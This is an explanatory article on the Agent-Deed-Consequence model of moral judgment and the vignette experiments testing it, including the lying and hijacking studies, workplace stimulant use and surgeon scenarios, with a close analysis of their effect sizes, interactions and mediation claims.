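# Vignette experiments testing the Agent-Deed-Consequence model of moral judgment

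## What does the Agent-Deed-Consequence model predict, and how can short stories test it?

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model is a psychological theory of how people make moral judgments, published in 2014 by the neuroethics researchers Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine. According to the model, people judge a situation morally by quickly evaluating the character or intentions of the person who acts (the Agent), what that person does (the Deed), and what results (the Consequence). These three evaluations then combine into one verdict. Since 2018, Dubljević and several colleagues have tested the model mainly with vignette experiments, in which people rate the conduct in a short story whose details the researchers vary at random. The stories concern a husband who may lie to his wife, a hijacked airplane, drug use at work, and everyday driving.

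The model concerns intuitive moral judgments, which people make quickly and without reasoning they could retrace. These judgments are stable in some ways and surprisingly flexible in others. Lying is the standard example. *Study Offers Insight Into How People Judge Good From Bad*, a press release from North Carolina State University, notes that most people would call lying immoral, but most would also approve of lying to Nazis about where Jewish families are. Telling the truth can be immoral if someone does it maliciously and causes harm, so a rule about the act alone cannot cover both cases.

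### Three moral theories and an easier question

Each component reflects one of the main traditions in moral philosophy. Virtue ethicists look first at the person's character and intentions, deontologists ask whether the act itself is forbidden or required as a duty, and consequentialists weigh the resulting harms and benefits. Dubljević and Racine argue that each tradition bases a whole ethics on one part of ordinary moral judgment, which would explain why each sounds right in some cases and outlandish in others.

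The mechanism they propose is attribute substitution, an idea from research on judgment under uncertainty. As Daniel Kahneman explained in his 2002 Nobel lecture, this happens when a person sets out to assess one thing, the target attribute, but instead assesses a related thing that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute. For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may instead judge whether examples of quick break-ups come easily to mind. People who do this understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one.

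*The ADC of moral judgment* (Dubljević and Racine, 2014) treats blameworthiness or praiseworthiness as the target attribute in moral judgment. Whether a man deserves blame is a hard question, so the mind answers three easier ones: whether he is a decent person, whether that kind of act is wrong, and whether it turned out well. Dubljević and Racine assign each question its own unconscious process. The outputs combine rapidly into an intuition, which slower conscious thought may later correct. In Kahneman's examples, one easy question replaces one hard question. The ADC model has three substitutes, so it also needs a rule for combining the answers, and much of the uncertainty about the model comes from that rule.

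Kahneman describes a fairly direct test of substitution. One group of people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely a fictional student, Tom W., resembled the typical student in each. Another group ranked the same fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, even though the experimenters had written the sketch of Tom W. to fit the less popular fields, so sound estimates of likelihood should have produced the opposite pattern. The vignette experiments on the ADC model instead show which parts of a story affect a rating. Their results fit with substitution, but the same pattern would appear if readers deliberately weighed agent, deed and consequence and never swapped one question for another.

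### What the formulas commit the model to

Dubljević and Racine write the model in signs. A plus marks a good component, a minus marks a bad one, and MJ stands for moral judgment, so [A+][D-][C+] = [MJ+] means that a good person who does something wrong with a good result is judged favourably. Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023), in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, illustrate several combinations with a drowning baby. Dubljević (2015), in *An interesting time for the study of moral judgment and cognition*, applies the model to a real case from 2002, when police in Frankfurt held a man suspected of kidnapping an eleven-year-old boy. The officer in charge threatened the suspect with serious pain unless he revealed where the boy was. The suspect told them, but the boy was already dead. Dubljević codes the case as [A+][D-][C?] = [MJ?], treating the officer as virtuous, the act as wrong,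 the outcome as unclear and the public as divided. If the outcome were clearly good or clearly bad, the judgment would have the same sign as the outcome.

| Agent | Deed | Consequence | Judgment | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | A courageous woman jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby, and everyone survives |
| + | + | - | + | She jumps in, but the baby drowns |
| + | - | + | + | She attacks someone who is trying to drown the baby, and saves it |
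| - | + | + | + | A person of doubtful character does what duty demands, and it ends well |
| + | - | - | - | The Frankfurt officer makes the threat, but the suspect is innocent and the child dies |
| - | - | - | - | A sadist attacks a woman, and she dies |

All six rows fit a majority vote, in which any two of the three components determine the judgment, but this is not the model's rule. A majority vote gives every component the same weight, whereas Sattler and colleagues leave open whether the mind simply adds the components up or weights them differently from one situation to the next. The prediction for mixed cases is also tentative: people "may be more likely" to excuse a bad outcome. The table omits two combinations, both with a bad Agent. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) ask whether the conduct is acceptable in one of them, where a drug dealer with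 illegal goods in the car drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital, and the child dies anyway.

The model's firm predictions are narrower than its formulas suggest. *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) reduces the model to three hypotheses, one each for the Agent, the Deed and the Consequence. Each hypothesis is that people will find a situation more acceptable if that element is good instead of bad. These are comparisons that don't specify where on a rating scale acceptable conduct becomes unacceptable, so a rating can rise as predicted and still stay low.

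The hypotheses also don't rank the components by strength or predict what happens when they conflict. Five years later, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, still called the effect of such conflicts unclear. Some later papers predict an order of strength, but they take it from earlier results, not from the model. Almost any ranking of the three components would therefore be compatible with the model. It would count against the model if a component made no difference to people's ratings or had the opposite effect to the one predicted. The hypotheses also rule out that people judge by the act alone or by results alone, because two of the three effects should then be zero.

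### From one story to eight

A vignette experiment testing the model uses a single scenario with two descriptions of each component. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023) describes a scenario in which a parent is driving a child to school. The parent is caring or abusive (agent), brakes at a yellow light or runs a red one (deed), and gets the child to school on time or causes an accident (consequence). Combining these descriptions gives eight versions, from A+D+C+ to A-D-C-, which researchers call a 2 x 2 x 2 design. Each participant reads one randomly assigned version and gives an acceptability rating. In the 2018 experiments the question was "how morally acceptable is what the man did in this situation?", with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("absolutely").

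Researchers write all eight versions so that they can measure the effects of Agent, Deed and Consequence separately. Outside the laboratory, considerate people tend to behave well and careful behaviour tends to end well, so researchers could not tell from opinions about real events which of the three a favourable verdict rests on. Across the eight versions, a good Deed appears equally often with a good and a bad Agent, and equally often with a good and a bad Consequence. Researchers can therefore isolate the effect of the Deed by subtracting the average rating of the four versions with a bad Deed from the average of the four with a good Deed. They also assign readers to versions at random, which spreads strict and lenient people roughly equally across the versions. If the ratings still differ between versions by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the wording.

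That supports a causal claim about the story's wording, but it does not guarantee that each phrase affects only its own component. A parent who runs a red light with a child in the car also looks like a worse parent, so a description of the Deed can change a reader's view of the Agent. Researchers use manipulation checks to find out whether readers see the good description of a component as better than the bad one. These checks catch descriptions that readers don't interpret as intended, but they do not by themselves rule out effects on other components.

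Researchers also choose how many versions each person sees. In a within-subject design, one person rates several versions, or all eight. This yields a lot of data from few people and lets researchers compare each person's ratings with one another, so differences in how severely people judge in general don't affect the comparison. The drawback is that readers can see what changes from version to version. They may tire, work out what the study is about, or rate one version by contrast with the one before. In a between-subject design, each person rates a single version of a scenario and has nothing to compare it with, but the study needs far more participants. Dubljević and colleagues used both designs. In their first experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions of one story, giving 4,200 ratings. In their second, 786 people each read one version of two different stories, or about 98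 people per version.

### Reading the ratings

Four invented numbers are enough to explain the statistics in these studies. Suppose the Agent is always the same, and readers give the following average ratings:

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bad deed | 2 | 4 |
| Good deed | 7 | 7 |

The main effect of the Deed is the average change in the rating when the Deed goes from bad to good. Ratings average 7 for good deeds and 3 for bad deeds, so the main effect is 4 points. Ratings average 5.5 for good outcomes and 4.5 for bad outcomes, so the main effect of the outcome is 1 point.

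That 1 point is a little misleading, because in the table a good outcome adds 2 points after a bad deed and nothing after a good one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on the valence of another (whether it is good or bad). An interaction can even hide an effect completely. If a good outcome added 2 points after a bad deed and took away 2 after a good one, its main effect would be zero, and anyone who looked only at main effects would conclude that outcomes do not matter. According to the ADC model, conflicts between components should show up as interactions. Dubljević and colleagues did not predict the direction of these interactions in advance. They thought that a good Agent and a good Deed might reinforce each other, and that a bad Deed with a good result might produce conflicting intuitions.

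A standardised effect is the difference in ratings divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings scatter around the average. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the Deed effect of 4 points becomes 1.6 and the outcome effect of 1 point becomes 0.4. The best-known such measure is Cohen's d. Standardising helps when scatter differs between stories. In the second experiment from 2018, the standard deviation was about 3.5 for the story about lying and 2.8 for the hijacking, so a gap of 2 points would equal 0.57 standard deviations in the first story and 0.71 in the second.

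### Why not trolley problems?

Earlier experimenters relied heavily on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge variant, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Such cases make readers weigh the rule against killing against the number of lives saved, which in ADC terms is Deed against Consequence. Readers learn almost nothing about the person who has to choose. Cecchini and colleagues regard this as a central defect because there is separate evidence that people care a good deal about character and intention.

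Readers may also make assumptions about an agent's character when a story doesn't describe it. Dubljević and Racine partly attribute the different reactions to the two cases to these tacit assumptions, which most trolley experiments neither control nor measure. If they are right, the Agent component influenced judgments in those experiments too.

The other complaint is that the cases are unrealistic. Cecchini and colleagues note that some people find trolley cases funny, a reaction that doesn't fit a decision about death. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), writing about moral psychology in general, worried that how people think about these unusual situations may not reflect how they judge a wider range of situations, though they saw little wrong with studying dilemmas as such. The ADC researchers responded with somewhat more mundane stories, though the 2018 hijacking story still has a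 martial arts instructor confront an armed jewel thief aboard an eight-seat airplane.

### Measuring what people say they care about

If the three components correspond to three moral theories, people who lean towards one theory might give its component more weight. To test this, Dubljević and colleagues wrote a questionnaire, the Preferences for Precepts Implied in Moral Theories (PPIMT). Its fifteen items, five per theory, each complete a statement about what matters to the respondent in deciding whether something is moral or immoral. One virtue-ethics item is whether the people involved "have good or bad intentions". A deontological one is whether they "respect or do not respect certain rules", and a consequentialist one is whether they "cause happiness or suffering". Respondents rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7 and don't have to choose between theories, so the same person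 can score high on all three.

In a pretest, members of philosophy networks also rated how strongly they identified as virtue ethicists, deontologists or consequentialists. Each rating correlated with the matching part of the questionnaire (0.40, 0.48 and 0.48, respectively) but not with the other two parts. These correlations are moderate for people who know the theories by name. The answers also fell into three distinct groups, but Dubljević and colleagues concede that similar wording within each group may have contributed to this. For example, "good or bad aims" and "good or bad goals" are nearly the same item. Pflanzer and colleagues later used a version with eleven items.

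### The evidence before 2018

None of this existed when the model appeared. According to *How do we make moral judgements?* (2014), a press release from their Montreal institute, IRCM, Dubljević and Racine worked from a review of fifteen years of experiments, including brain-imaging studies. Other researchers had run those experiments for other purposes. Dubljević and colleagues describe the support available before 2018 as indirect, because it consisted of explaining existing findings after the fact. Such explanations are fairly easy to produce with a model that has three components and no fixed weights.

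Some of the early argument for the ADC model was directed against competing theories. In the 2015 essay, Dubljević cites a study in which American respondents judged the torture of an American soldier and of a Sri Lankan soldier about equally severely, but became emotionally aroused only over the American. This result counts against the view that moral judgment is nothing but emotion, but it does little to show that judgment has three parts. Dubljević wrote that it would be premature to call the model true, or better than its remaining rivals among theories of moral intuition. The first experiments to vary Agent, Deed and Consequence together as a test of the model came in 2018.

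## What did the 2018 experiments on lying and a hijacking find?

For the first direct test of the model, Dubljević and colleagues wrote seven scenarios and discarded five. Four experts in moral philosophy, survey methods and moral psychology reviewed the drafts, and the team dropped one as implausible. Eighteen people then thought aloud as they read the remaining six, and the team dropped two more because they kept asking for clarification. Members of the philosophy networks read the last four scenarios and rated how "bad", "immoral", "unethical", "wrong" and "horrible" a single component was. Two scenarios failed this manipulation check.

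The two survivors are a story about a possible case of syphilis, which Dubljević and colleagues class as low-stakes, and a high-stakes story about a hijacked airplane:

| | Syphilis | Airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A man steps on a bloody needle. His doctor suspects syphilis and takes a blood sample. | An armed jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board decides what to do. |
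| Good / bad Agent | He has been loyal to his wife / has been cheating on her | He wants to protect innocent people / wants to keep the stolen jewels |
| Good / bad Deed | He tells her what the doctor suspects / lies to her about it | He calms the thief / cripples him |
| Good / bad Consequence | It was a false alarm / he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms | The pilot and four passengers survive / die |

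The philosophers' role in the pretest later caused some confusion. NC State said in its press release that philosophers and the general public had made moral judgments in similar ways, but the published paper reports no such comparison. In 2025 Pflanzer and colleagues, including Dubljević, wrote that the model had been tested on laypeople but not yet on professional philosophers.

Participants in the main experiments were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They received 80 cents each. Everyone answered the acceptability question twice, once for themselves and once for society. The two answers correlated above 0.9, so the researchers averaged them.

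### The size of the effects

In Experiment 1, 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In Experiment 2, 786 people rated one version of each story. The table gives the main effects in points on the ten-point scale. The figures in brackets are rough standardised effects, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, Experiment 1 | 1.86 (0.52) | 4.44 (1.24) | 0.55 (0.15) |
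| Syphilis, Experiment 2 | 2.05 (0.58) | 4.17 (1.19) | 1.21 (0.35) |
| Airplane, Experiment 2 | 0.50 (0.18) | 1.46 (0.51) | 2.93 (1.04) |

All nine effects are statistically significant and in the predicted direction, so the model's three hypotheses held in both stories. The bracketed figures are somewhat lower than the usual Cohen's d because the standard deviation includes variation caused by the differences between versions. In Experiment 2, the three components together explained about 47% of the variation in ratings of the syphilis story and 34% for the airplane story.

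Dubljević and colleagues repeated the syphilis story in Experiment 2 because people who see all eight versions may respond to the contrasts between them. They concluded that the second experiment ruled this out. That is reasonable for Agent and Deed, where the differences between the two experiments could be due to chance. But the effect of the Consequence more than doubled, and the increase of 0.66 points is over three times its standard error.

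A likely explanation is that people who see both endings side by side easily notice that the conduct was the same. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery told people about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a filled bath while she answers the phone. The child drowns in one version and is fine in the other. When separate groups read the two versions, the outcome changed ratings of how wrong she was by 0.44 standard deviations. When the same people read both, the effect fell to 0.16, and 89% of them rated the two mothers as equally wrong. Experiment 1 therefore probably understates how much outcomes matter when someone judges a single event, as people usually do outside a study.

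### Counting the plus signs

Readers can also use the published regressions to calculate a rating for each version and compare it with the model's formulas. The regressions used here include every interaction, so their predictions are in effect the average ratings.

| Version | Syphilis, Experiment 1 | Syphilis, Experiment 2 | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+D+C+ | 8.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| A+D+C- | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
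| A+D-C+ | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| A-D+C+ | 6.2 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| A+D-C- | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| A-D+C- | 6.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| A-D-C+ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| A-D-C- | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

Dubljević and colleagues set no threshold for acceptable conduct, which is needed to compare these numbers with a plus or a minus. The midpoint of the scale, 5.5, is an obvious choice. By that threshold, the formula [A+][D-][C+] = [MJ+] fails in the syphilis story, where a loyal husband who lies about what turns out to be a false alarm gets only 4.0 or 4.3. The same combination of signs gets 8.3 in the airplane story.

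A majority vote also fails in the opposite direction. A greedy instructor who cripples the thief has two minuses, but his conduct is rated 7.7 if everyone survives. Moving the threshold would not help, because in Experiment 1 an adulterer who tells his wife the truth before she falls ill has only one plus but is rated 6.0, well above the loyal liar, who has two pluses. Any threshold low enough to pass the liar would also pass the adulterer.

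The published formulas are easier to satisfy than a majority vote because they don't cover every combination. For the syphilis story alone, a threshold of about 3.5 would satisfy all of them. But the same 786 people also judged the airplane story, where a well-meaning instructor who cripples the thief and fails to save anyone was rated 5.0. The model predicts a negative judgment for his combination, [A+][D-][C-]. No single threshold can make his 5.0 negative and the liar's 4.3 positive. The formulas would need a separate threshold for each story, and the model provides no way to set one.

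These results are compatible with the three hypotheses, which only compare good and bad descriptions of the same component. But they show that the components' signs alone poorly predict whether people will find something acceptable. A weighted sum of the components, with different weights for each story, would fit far better, but so far those weights have to be estimated from the ratings themselves.

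### When one component changes another

In the syphilis story, the man's character affected his rating more when he was honest. In Experiment 1, loyalty raised his rating by 1.0 to 1.5 points when he lied and by 2.3 to 2.6 points when he told the truth. The pattern was stronger in Experiment 2. When he lied and his wife fell ill, his rating was about 1.9 whether or not he had been faithful.

Dubljević and colleagues connect this with a common belief that good people do good deeds. In their pretest interviews, several people doubted that a man described as loyal was really loyal if he lied to his wife, and supposed that he had never had the chance to cheat. They took the lie as information about the Agent too, so some of the Deed's 4-point effect may come from a change in what people thought of the man. This is a problem for a model with three separate evaluations, and the published manipulation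 checks cannot show whether it happened.

In Experiment 2, the lucky false alarm also raised the rating of the lie more if the man had been loyal (by 2.3 points) than if he had cheated (by 0.9). The researchers relate this to the belief that good people sometimes do bad things to achieve good results. That explanation doesn't fit the story very well, because the lie doesn't cause the false alarm.

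Most of these patterns disappeared or reversed in the airplane scenario. The instructor's motive made a clear difference only when he crippled the thief and everyone died. A good outcome also halved the effect of the Deed. Calming the thief instead of crippling him raised the score by about 2 points if the passengers died, but only 1 if they survived. In the NC State press release, Dubljević took this to mean that saving many lives can justify violence in certain conditions. But the scale may be partly responsible, because even crippling the thief scored about 8 out of 10 when the passengers survived, which left little room for a better deed to score higher. Whatever the cause, the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the Deed "was never rendered less relevant by the other components".

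The interactions were statistically detectable but explained little additional variation. Including them raised the share explained from 47% to 51% for the syphilis story in Experiment 2, and from 34% to 35% for the airplane story.

### Do different people judge differently?

Sex, age, education and people's sense of their own social status had no significant effect in either experiment. In Experiment 2, men rated the syphilis story 0.15 points higher than women and the airplane story 0.21 points lower. The margins of error allow a gap of about half a point in either story, so these results rule out large differences between men and women but not small ones. Dubljević and colleagues note that everyone came from a single Western society and that the youngest participant in Experiment 2 was 20, so the experiment could not have detected differences that matter earlier in moral development.

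They also used the PPIMT questionnaire to test whether people respond more to the component that matches their preferred moral theory. Three PPIMT scores, three components and two stories give 18 possible interactions. Three were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

The strongest of the three interactions was in the airplane story, as the theory would suggest. The outcome shifted judgments by about 3.9 points among people one standard deviation above average on the consequentialist score, and by about 2.0 points among people one standard deviation below. This interaction easily survives a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but the other two do not. One of those two also makes intuitive sense, since people who said they cared about intentions and motives responded more strongly to whether the husband was loyal.

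The other result is odd because people who said they cared about rules and duties responded more strongly to the outcome of the hijacking. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that the deontological instruction to ignore consequences may make consequences more noticeable. But the result may just be chance, since it was one of 18 tests and had a p-value of 0.033. None of the three PPIMT scores significantly changed the effect of the Deed in either story. The researchers advise caution about all of these results, partly because no interaction appeared in both stories.

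### Stakes or story?

Before Experiment 2, Dubljević and colleagues considered that the Deed might become irrelevant once the consequences were serious enough. It still mattered, but the components' order of influence changed. In the syphilis story, the Deed had the largest effect, followed by the Agent and then the Consequence. In the airplane story, the Consequence had the largest effect, followed by the Deed and then the Agent. The researchers concluded that no component is inherently the strongest and that the weights seem to depend on context. The NC State press release was more specific, stating that the stakes determine which component matters most.

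The cautious conclusion is well supported. The same people judged both stories, so a difference between samples cannot explain the reversal. But each level of stakes has only one story, and the stories differ in more than how many people could die. The bad Agent is an unfaithful husband in one and a man with a greedy motive in the other. One bad Deed is a lie to a spouse, while the other is violence against an armed criminal, which many readers may not consider very bad. Whether the man has syphilis also doesn't depend on what he tells his wife, whereas the passengers live or die "as a result" of what the instructor does. Any of these differences could have changed the weights.

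In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn and his co-authors (2025) show how much a result can depend on the choice of story. They reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of stories to test whether revealing someone's secret wrongdoing is more acceptable if the wrongdoing was intentional. On average it was, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect, so a researcher who had used only one of those pairs would have reached a different conclusion. They argue that five to ten carefully chosen stories are enough in many situations. A cleaner test of the ADC model would keep the husband and the lie but vary how dangerous the disease is, and repeat this with several other stories.

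#### How bad is "bad"?

A component can also have a large effect simply because its good and bad descriptions are further apart. The philosophers' ratings from the pretest give some idea of these distances, in standard deviations:

| | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 1.13 | 1.43 | 0.65 |
| Airplane | 0.74 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the syphilis story, the distances have the same order as the effects, with the Deed largest, then the Agent, then the Consequence. The Deed may have had the largest effect because lying and telling the truth are further apart than a false alarm and a curable illness, rather than because people care most about deeds. From the syphilis story to the airplane story, the distance grows for the Consequence and shrinks for the Deed and the Agent, and the effects change in the same directions.

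Wording probably doesn't explain everything, because in the airplane story the distances for Deed and Consequence are nearly equal, yet Consequence had twice the effect of Deed. The comparison is also rough. The researchers standardised the scores for each component separately, so 1 unit of Agent may not equal 1 unit of Deed, and each distance comes from only 48 to 61 philosophers, split between the good and bad descriptions. The Agent and Deed figures for the syphilis story are too close to rank confidently.

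#### A question about what the man did

Participants rated how acceptable "what the man did" was. That phrase refers to the Deed, so someone who takes it literally could ignore the man's past and his luck. But the question began with "Taking all circumstances into consideration", which encourages people to weigh everything in the story.

There is evidence that the choice of question can greatly affect how much outcomes count in moral judgment. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied what a person believed, what they wanted and whether harm occurred, in eight different settings. In one, a woman welding in a sculpture class may burn her partner's hand. Whether harm occurred explained only 3% of the variation in average ratings when people judged how wrong or how permissible the behaviour was, but 22% when they judged how much blame the person deserved and 20% when they judged punishment.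 Dubljević and colleagues asked about acceptability, which is closest to permissibility, so they may have picked the kind of question on which outcomes count least.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) gave 64 stories to French psychology students and found no clear difference between judgments of wrongness and blame in how much intent and outcome mattered. Dubljević and colleagues asked the same question about both of their stories, so its wording alone cannot explain why the order of the components changed. The wording could still have made the Deed look stronger, and the outcome weaker, in both stories.

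The researchers acknowledge some of these limits. They consider the extensive pretesting a strength but accept that it left them with few scenarios. They also say that the interactions could differ between the two stories because of the stakes or because of the situations themselves, and they call for tests with other situations. Sattler and colleagues wrote in 2023 that lying seemed to outweigh the other components in low-stakes situations and that firmer conclusions would require testing other kinds of bad deeds. Their experiment replaced the lie with drug use at work.

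## Do the same judgments decide whom people will work with?

The 2018 experiments only asked readers to rate how acceptable someone's conduct was. Sattler and colleagues also asked whether readers would want to work with that person. In their story, Alexandra works for a company in financial difficulty, where small groups have a day to come up with new product ideas. She has a reputation for being either very lazy or very dedicated. To prepare, she either takes a small dose of the illegal amphetamine "speed" or goes through all the relevant documents on customers and the market. Because of her preparation, her group's ideas turn out either a lot worse or a lot better than those of the other groups. Readers rated how morally acceptable Alexandra's conduct was, then whether they would want to work with her if they needed a teammate, both on scales from 1 to 10.

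The participants were 1,349 employed adults in Germany, with an average age of 50. They belonged to a survey panel that recruits at random by telephone and doesn't let people sign themselves up, so they probably resemble the working population better than the 2018 sample of online workers did. Each person read one version, so each version had about 169 readers. The table shows the main effects in points, with Cohen's d in brackets.

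| | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.51 (0.16) | 3.14 (1.17) | 1.27 (0.42) |
| Willingness to work with her | 0.74 (0.25) | 2.45 (0.90) | 1.86 (0.66) |

All six effects were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, so the model's three hypotheses held in another country and with a bad deed other than lying or violence. The Deed had the largest effect on both answers, as it did in Dubljević and colleagues' syphilis story. But the outcome counted for more when readers were choosing a teammate, and the drug counted for somewhat less, which makes sense if people want their own group to succeed.

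The paper gives the average acceptability after a bad outcome as 2.67, with a standard deviation of 3.610, but these two numbers are almost certainly swapped. An average of 3.61 fits the reported d of 0.42 and the overall average of 4.25, while an average of 2.67 would imply a d of about 0.64. The manuscript that Sattler and colleagues deposited has the same error, so the error predates the journal's typesetting.

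### After the drug, little else mattered

The published regressions also give an estimate for each version. These estimates may differ slightly from the true averages because the regressions leave out the interaction between Agent and Consequence.

| Version | Acceptability | Willingness |
|---|---|---|
| A+D+C+ | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| A-D+C+ | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| A+D+C- | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| A-D+C- | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| A+D-C+ | 2.8 | 3.3 |
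| A-D-C+ | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| A+D-C- | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| A-D-C- | 2.6 | 2.2 |

When Alexandra studied the documents, being dedicated rather than lazy raised her acceptability rating by 1.0 point, and a good outcome rather than a bad one raised it by 2.4. When she took speed, the same changes raised it by 0.03 and 0.14 points, neither significantly different from zero. The effect of the Deed, studying the documents rather than taking speed, therefore grew from 1.51 points when she was lazy and her group did badly to 4.77 points when she was dedicated and her group did well.

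These results fit the model poorly. Its hypotheses about the Agent and the Consequence hold on average, but only because of the readers who saw a good deed. Its formulas also predict judgments less accurately than they did in 2018. They predict a favourable judgment for [A+][D-][C+] and an unfavourable one for [A+][D-][C-], but the ratings are 2.8 and 2.6, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

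Sattler and colleagues suggest that readers regard drug use as morally tainting, whatever the motive, and any success that follows from it as undeserved. As with the high ratings in the airplane story, the scale may instead have been too narrow to show differences, because readers who think very badly of taking speed at work will choose 1 or 2 in every version.

The willingness ratings suggest that readers noticed the outcome. Even after Alexandra took speed, success made them about 0.8 points more willing to work with her but barely changed how acceptable they found her conduct. Some people apparently disapproved of what she did but still preferred a teammate who succeeded.

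### Would people let this surgeon operate?

Two further experiments from the same German panel help to explain the pattern. *Understanding Public Perspectives in Germany Towards Illegal Stimulant Use for Neurocognitive Enhancement* (Sattler, Cecchini and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgeon, instead of Alexandra, who wants to treat as many patients as possible, to make money or to help selflessly. Before an operation he studies the patient's files or takes speed. In the first experiment, with 1,346 people, he performs a routine foot operation with great success or makes a huge error. In the second, with 2,161 people, the dose is larger, the operation is on the heart, and the patient survives or dies. Readers rated how acceptable his conduct was and how willing they would be to have him operate on them.

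| Cohen's d | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: acceptability | 0.47 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Foot: willingness | 0.43 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Heart: acceptability | 0.51 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Heart: willingness | 0.52 | 1.16 | 0.35 |

The Deed again had by far the largest effect, and it again mattered more when the other two components were good. But character and outcome still mattered after a bad deed. For a surgeon who had taken speed, the regressions imply that a selfless motive raised acceptability by about half a point in both experiments, and a good outcome raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Those effects are small, but too large to attribute to chance. They also make it hard to explain Alexandra's results only by her scores being near the bottom of the scale, because the foot surgeon who took speed scored even lower (1.8 on average, against her 2.7) and his motive still made a difference.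 Perhaps readers learn more about a person's morals from greed or selflessness than from laziness or dedication.

Sattler and colleagues first explained the interactions as good components reinforcing one another, an idea already suggested in 2018. In the surgeon paper, they add that when someone who seemed good does something bad, it violates readers' expectations, so readers rate that person even lower. Both accounts predict the same ratings, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

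The surgeon vignettes also complicate the claim from 2018 that higher stakes make outcomes count for more, because the Consequence had a smaller effect when a life was at risk. Comparing the two surgeons is better than comparing a lie with a hijacking, since the profession, the motives and the drug stay the same. But the bad outcomes differ in more than severity. In the foot story the surgeon makes an error, whereas the heart patient simply dies during the operation, and readers may not blame the surgeon for that.

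### Does moral judgment explain the willingness?

Sattler and colleagues explain the Deed's effect on willingness as mediation, in which the Deed changes how readers judge Alexandra morally, and that judgment changes whether they want to work with her.

When Alexandra is dedicated and her group does well, studying the documents instead of taking speed raises the acceptability of her conduct by 4.77 points. Among readers of the same version, each extra point of acceptability goes with 0.559 more points of willingness to work with her. Multiplying these two numbers gives the indirect effect, 2.67 points, which supposedly runs through moral judgment. The direct effect is the 1.32-point difference that remains when acceptability is held equal. The two effects add up to the total difference in willingness, 3.99 points. When Alexandra is lazy and her group does badly, the indirect effect is only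 0.84 points and the direct effect is close to zero.

Random assignment supports part of this account by showing that the deed caused the differences in both acceptability and willingness. But how acceptable each reader found Alexandra's conduct was not randomly assigned. The 0.559 figure comes from comparing people who read the same story and reacted differently, and such people differ in other ways too. Someone who is relaxed about drugs, or who tends to pick high numbers, will give higher answers to both questions even if neither answer influences the other.

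Readers could also be excusing Alexandra because they would like her on their team. If willingness is treated as the intermediate step instead, about half of the Deed's effect on acceptability goes "through" willingness, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and the correlation of 0.70 between the two answers. The calculation can't show which order is right. Asking about acceptability first doesn't show this either, since people may adjust their second answer to be consistent with their first.

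Another difficulty is that taking speed and reading documents differ in legality, effort and usefulness to the group. A person with no moral objection to drugs could still prefer a teammate who has read the material. Similarly, the surgeon knows the patient's file in one version and may not in the other. If readers infer that Alexandra is incompetent or unreliable, that could lower both of their ratings, and the result would look like an effect of moral judgment.

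The 2023 paper calls moral judgment a "strong mediator". The surgeon paper is more careful, although the indirect effect makes up more than 80% of the total effect in both of its experiments. Sattler and colleagues write there that moral judgment "statistically accounted for" part of the association, and that this depends on the structure they assumed. They acknowledge that they measured neither trust nor perceived competence, and that people may have reacted to the crime or to presumed negligence. They recommend varying the drug, its legality and the surgeon's diligence separately, while holding signs of competence constant. For example, Alexandra could read the documents in every version, with only her use of a stimulant and its legality varying.

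### Stated willingness and real behaviour

Some scholars had supposed that the public would prefer hospitals whose staff take drugs to stay alert. The surgeon who took speed got average willingness ratings of only 1.6 and 2.0, which counts against that idea, at least for an illegal drug. However, these ratings are stated preferences. None of the participants had to work with Alexandra or undergo surgery, and their actual choices might differ.

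Intentions generally predict behaviour moderately well. Petzold and Wolbring's *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.47 between the two, so intentions account for about 22% of the variation in behaviour. For vignette experiments, though, it is more useful to test whether a change in the story has the same effect on answers as the corresponding change has on real conduct.

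Sattler and colleagues cite two studies in support of this. One, *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, compared survey answers with real votes on whether immigrants should become citizens. In the most accurate survey format, the effects of the immigrants' characteristics were on average within 2 percentage points of those in the real votes. The match was close, but people using that format compared two immigrants side by side, whereas readers of the teamwork story had nobody to compare Alexandra with.

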